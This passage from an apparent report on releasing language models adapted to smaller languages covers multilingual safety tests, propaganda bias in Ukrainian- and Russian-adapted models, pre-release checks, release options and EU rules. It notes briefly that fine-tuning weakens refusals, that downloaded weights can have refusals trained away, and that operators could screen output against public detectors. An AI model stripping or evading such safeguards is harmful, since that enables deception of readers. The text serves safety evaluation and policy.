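| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 36% | 5% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 32% | 15% | 16% | 45% |

Every model did best in English. SEA-LION was the safest of the six in Singlish and Tamil, but SeaLLM was the least safe in Singlish. The results also depended on the task. SEA-LION replied hatefully to hateful Tamil messages 0.1% of the time in one test, but 58% of the time in a harder version.

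Hu and colleagues didn't test the models that SEA-LION and SeaLLM were built from, so their results can't show whether regional tuning helped or harmed. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, including its own, although people checked a sample and mostly agreed with its labels.

### Contested political questions

A model can refuse every harmful request and still repeat propaganda when asked about history. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) examined this problem in Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models built on it: Lapa, adapted for Ukrainian; MamayLM, adapted for Ukrainian by the Bulgarian institute INSAIT; and Saiga, adapted for Russian.

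The researchers chose ten disputes about Ukraine and the war, such as whether Ukrainians are a separate nation and whether Ukraine has a Nazi regime. For each one, the model had to divide 100% between the internationally recognised account and the account in Russian propaganda. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, once as a long analytical task and once as a short conversational question.

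Lapa, a model adapted for Ukrainian, resisted Russian propaganda least on the analytical task in Russian. It gave the recognised account an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. On the claim of a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the recognised account 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both models listed similar facts, but Saiga called the claim propaganda, while Lapa treated the arguments for it as legitimate history. Lapa scored below the four-model average in all three languages, by 18.5 points in Russian, 12 in Ukrainian and 9.5 in English.

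Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's training included little political argument and little Russian, but they didn't examine the training data. The target language alone can't be the explanation, because MamayLM was also adapted for Ukrainian and scored almost the same as Saiga.

The percentages are only a rough measure of what a model would tell users. On the analytical task in Russian, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a separate Ukrainian nation was much stronger, but gave that account only 35%. It gave the same account 75% in the conversational version. The researchers ran each question five times with randomness switched off and got the same percentages each time, so the repeats added no evidence about how the models behave in normal use. Some topics caused no trouble. All four models gave the recognised account of Crimea's annexation 75% on the analytical task in Russian, and Lapa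 never went below 60% on the killings at Bucha.

### Checks before release

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Run every test on the original model as well as the adapted one. Otherwise, nobody can tell which problems the training caused.
2. Test in English, in the target language and in any other language that users are likely to use.
3. Combine translated requests, corrected by native speakers, with requests those speakers write about local dangers.
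4. Include harmless requests, to catch a model that refuses too much or has stopped making sense.
5. Ask native readers to sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and nonsense.
6. Ask about locally contested subjects in several wordings, and read the full answers.

Translated tests alone miss dangers that their English-speaking writers didn't think of. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that gpt-oss-20b described toxic local products as safe for people when asked in Hausa. Some languages already have suitable tests. The review lists Qorgau for Kazakh and Russian, IndoSafety for Indonesian languages, and LSR for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, but finds that African languages have fewer tests than the languages of other multilingual regions.

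The test doesn't have to be large. If a model complies with 18% of requests, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points with 100 requests and 3.6 with 440. A test of 100 requests would easily have detected the small Gemma model's rise from 18% to 60% in Portuguese, but not a rise from 18% to 22%.

If the adapted model does worse, the builder can train more gently or add examples of good refusals in the target language. Refusals copied from a stronger model can weaken safeguards if they are ambiguous. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which such refusals made the student model's safeguards up to 16.6 points less reliable, and removing them reduced the damage. Shin and Hwang (2026) copy the layers most important for safety from a well-protected model into one adapted to a low-resource language. This method improved safety without lowering general test scores and requires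 no training.

A separate guard model can also screen requests and answers. Guard models have the same language problem, but they may need little data. ConsistentGuard, one of the guard models in the review, outperformed larger classifiers after training on 1,000 examples.

Guard models work only where the builder controls the service. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the guard or train the refusals away, as someone did with the Llama versions that CopyCop probably used. Refusals in an open-weight model mainly protect ordinary users, such as a teenager asking about a dangerous product, and do little to stop a determined operator.

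### What each way of releasing a model achieves

| Choice | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can use, test and improve the model | The builder can't recall it or prevent misuse |
| Gated access (the builder approves each user) | The builder can screen users and widen access later | Someone has to judge applications, and an approved user can leak the file |
| Hosted service | The builder can filter answers, watermark them and close accounts | It costs money to run, and users depend on the host |
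| Texts and code, but no model | Others can study detection | Others can train a similar model |
| Neither model nor texts | Publication gives bad actors little direct help | Outsiders can't easily check the results or build detectors |
| Open weights with a detector | Newsrooms can check for the model's unaltered output | Further training can make the detector less accurate |

The Italian and Walliserdeutsch teams made different choices about release. Besides the 15,000 generated passages, Puccetti and colleagues published their code, readers' ratings of 400 texts, and 600,000 altered passages for testing detectors. They withheld the models because these were best suited to running content farms, but invited researchers to request them. The training articles were already public, so anyone with moderate skills and about $100 could make a similar model. Withholding the models therefore mostly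 made misuse less convenient rather than preventing it. It was still reasonable, because a model that only continues Italian news stories has few legitimate uses.

Kucharavy and colleagues share their code, prompts, text samples and model only on request. They also stopped developing the model before it was good enough for real deception. Withholding the samples matters more for Walliserdeutsch than it would for Italian, because so little of the dialect is available in writing. But the paper gives the main training settings, so anyone who can persuade a few speakers to write 15 short texts can repeat the experiment. The restriction also means that nobody can train a detector on the team's texts without asking for them.

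Releasing a detector with the model deserves more attention. A builder can generate thousands of labelled training texts in a few hours, while investigators would struggle to collect that many. With open weights, investigators can also compute the probabilities that methods like DetectGPT need. However, operators could use a public detector to select articles that it doesn't flag. Puccetti and colleagues raise the same concern about public tools for detecting watermarks.

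### The case for openness

For most language communities, the benefits of an open model are large and the alternatives are poor. A school, archive or local broadcaster can keep running the model on its own machines even if a foreign company raises its prices, drops the language or closes. It can also keep private recordings and letters on site. Speakers who can use their language with a computer have one less reason to switch to a more widely spoken language.

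Keeping adapted models closed can deprive a community of useful tools, as has happened with speech recognition for Swiss German, whose dialects have about five million speakers. According to *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), developers had adapted three models with good reported results, but one was withdrawn over licensing, one was proprietary and one was never released. Archives that want to transcribe dialect recordings couldn't use any of them. None of the developers had reported tests on other collections of recordings, so it was also unclear how well the models would work elsewhere.

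Public weights also let outsiders test a model's safety. Hawkins and colleagues could retrain and test hundreds of models because the weights were public, and Kamińska and Klynina could compare Lapa, MamayLM and Saiga for the same reason. If Lapa had been available only to selected partners, its weakness in Russian might have gone unnoticed.

How to release an adapted model should depend on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from models already available. Withholding it protects almost nobody if other models already write the language well. The benefit and risk of release are both highest when the model is the first to write the language fluently. In that case, the builder could start with gated access for newspapers, schools and researchers, test the model with them, and release it openly later. Starting with gated access is safer because the builder can't recall a model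 after an open release.

A builder can also release only the versions that people need. An assistant that answers questions about public services is useful to many people, while a model trained to imitate the local newspaper has fewer good uses and more bad ones. Publishing the assistant still gives others a better starting point for building the newspaper model, but they would have to do the extra training themselves.

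### Which rules reach a small fine-tuner

The base model's licence usually sets the first rules. According to Kucharavy and colleagues, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences prohibit using the models to deceive people intentionally. The team considered its own experiment allowed because the participants had agreed to take part and the team distributed no models or prompts. A builder can also add conditions. *SwissBERT* (2023), a model adapted to Swiss news in German, French, Italian and Romansh, has public weights, but its licence forbids commercial use. Its documentation warns that it may have memorised information about past events that is no longer in the public interest. Licences mostly restrain people who intend to obey them, and CopyCop's operators apparently used Llama for deception despite the prohibition.

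The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, but these rarely apply to someone who fine-tunes one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The Italian run used roughly a hundred-thousandth. The law firm Freshfields says that a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original amount should instead use a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models classed as posing systemic risk. Even NorMistral, which took about 1.7 × 10²² operations by the rule of thumb used earlier, would reach only half the lower limit.

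CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third figure as indicative. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small training run could in theory do that, although the Commission's FAQ treats computation as the deciding factor. Computation is a poor guide to the problems described above, since training on 1,000 harmless examples quadrupled one model's compliance with harmful requests in Portuguese.

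A few large adaptations may cross the threshold, and their builders could then benefit from the Act's partial exemption for open-source models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that builders lose the exemption if they charge for the model, or if they collect personal data from people who want access and don't use it strictly for security. A builder who screens applicants should therefore collect only what the screening requires.

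The Act's labelling duties don't depend on how much computation the training took, so they matter more to small builders. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Sidley confirms that this includes text, and Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes an exception for tools that only assist with editing. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with a grace period, now over, until 2 December for systems already on the market.

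Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless an editor has approved it. An automated news site with no editor would therefore need to label its articles. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with some allowance for smaller firms, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show compliance with the marking and labelling rules. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the Commission has published guidelines on these duties.

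A small builder may struggle to meet the marking duty, because watermarks often fail on instruction-tuned models and work better in some languages than in others. A covert operator outside the EU is unlikely to comply, and could name an editor who does not exist.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, target companies that develop the most powerful models. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the laws are unlikely to affect a university group, a team of volunteers or a content farm.

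### What is left for others to do

The law therefore leaves most small adaptations unregulated. That is good for language communities, but it means preventing misuse depends largely on others. Developers of base models are best placed to improve safeguards, because safety training works poorly in languages the model barely learned in pretraining. They can test refusals in more languages before release and publish the safety examples they used, so builders can mix them into their training data.

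Puccetti and colleagues go further and propose compulsory watermarks for models that are sold or openly published. The watermark would ideally be built into the weights, and a public library of detectors would show which model had probably written a text, so investigators would no longer have to guess the base model. Puccetti and colleagues accept that operators could evade the watermark, but expect this to become more expensive. The watermark would have to survive fine-tuning into another language, and models already downloaded would remain unmarked.

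Websites that host models could ask uploaders to report the results of refusal tests run in the target language before and after adaptation. Social media platforms need moderators who can read the language, because some operators ignore both licences and labelling laws. For the smallest languages, paying a local newsroom or university to review suspicious accounts may be more realistic than hiring staff.

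Communities have some influence because only their members can write a good test of local dangers or judge whether an answer about a local dispute is fair. Local publishers can also license their text on condition that the builder tests the model with native speakers and agrees with them on how to release it. These terms will bind a university or broadcaster that wants to keep working with the community, but not someone who copies the text without permission.
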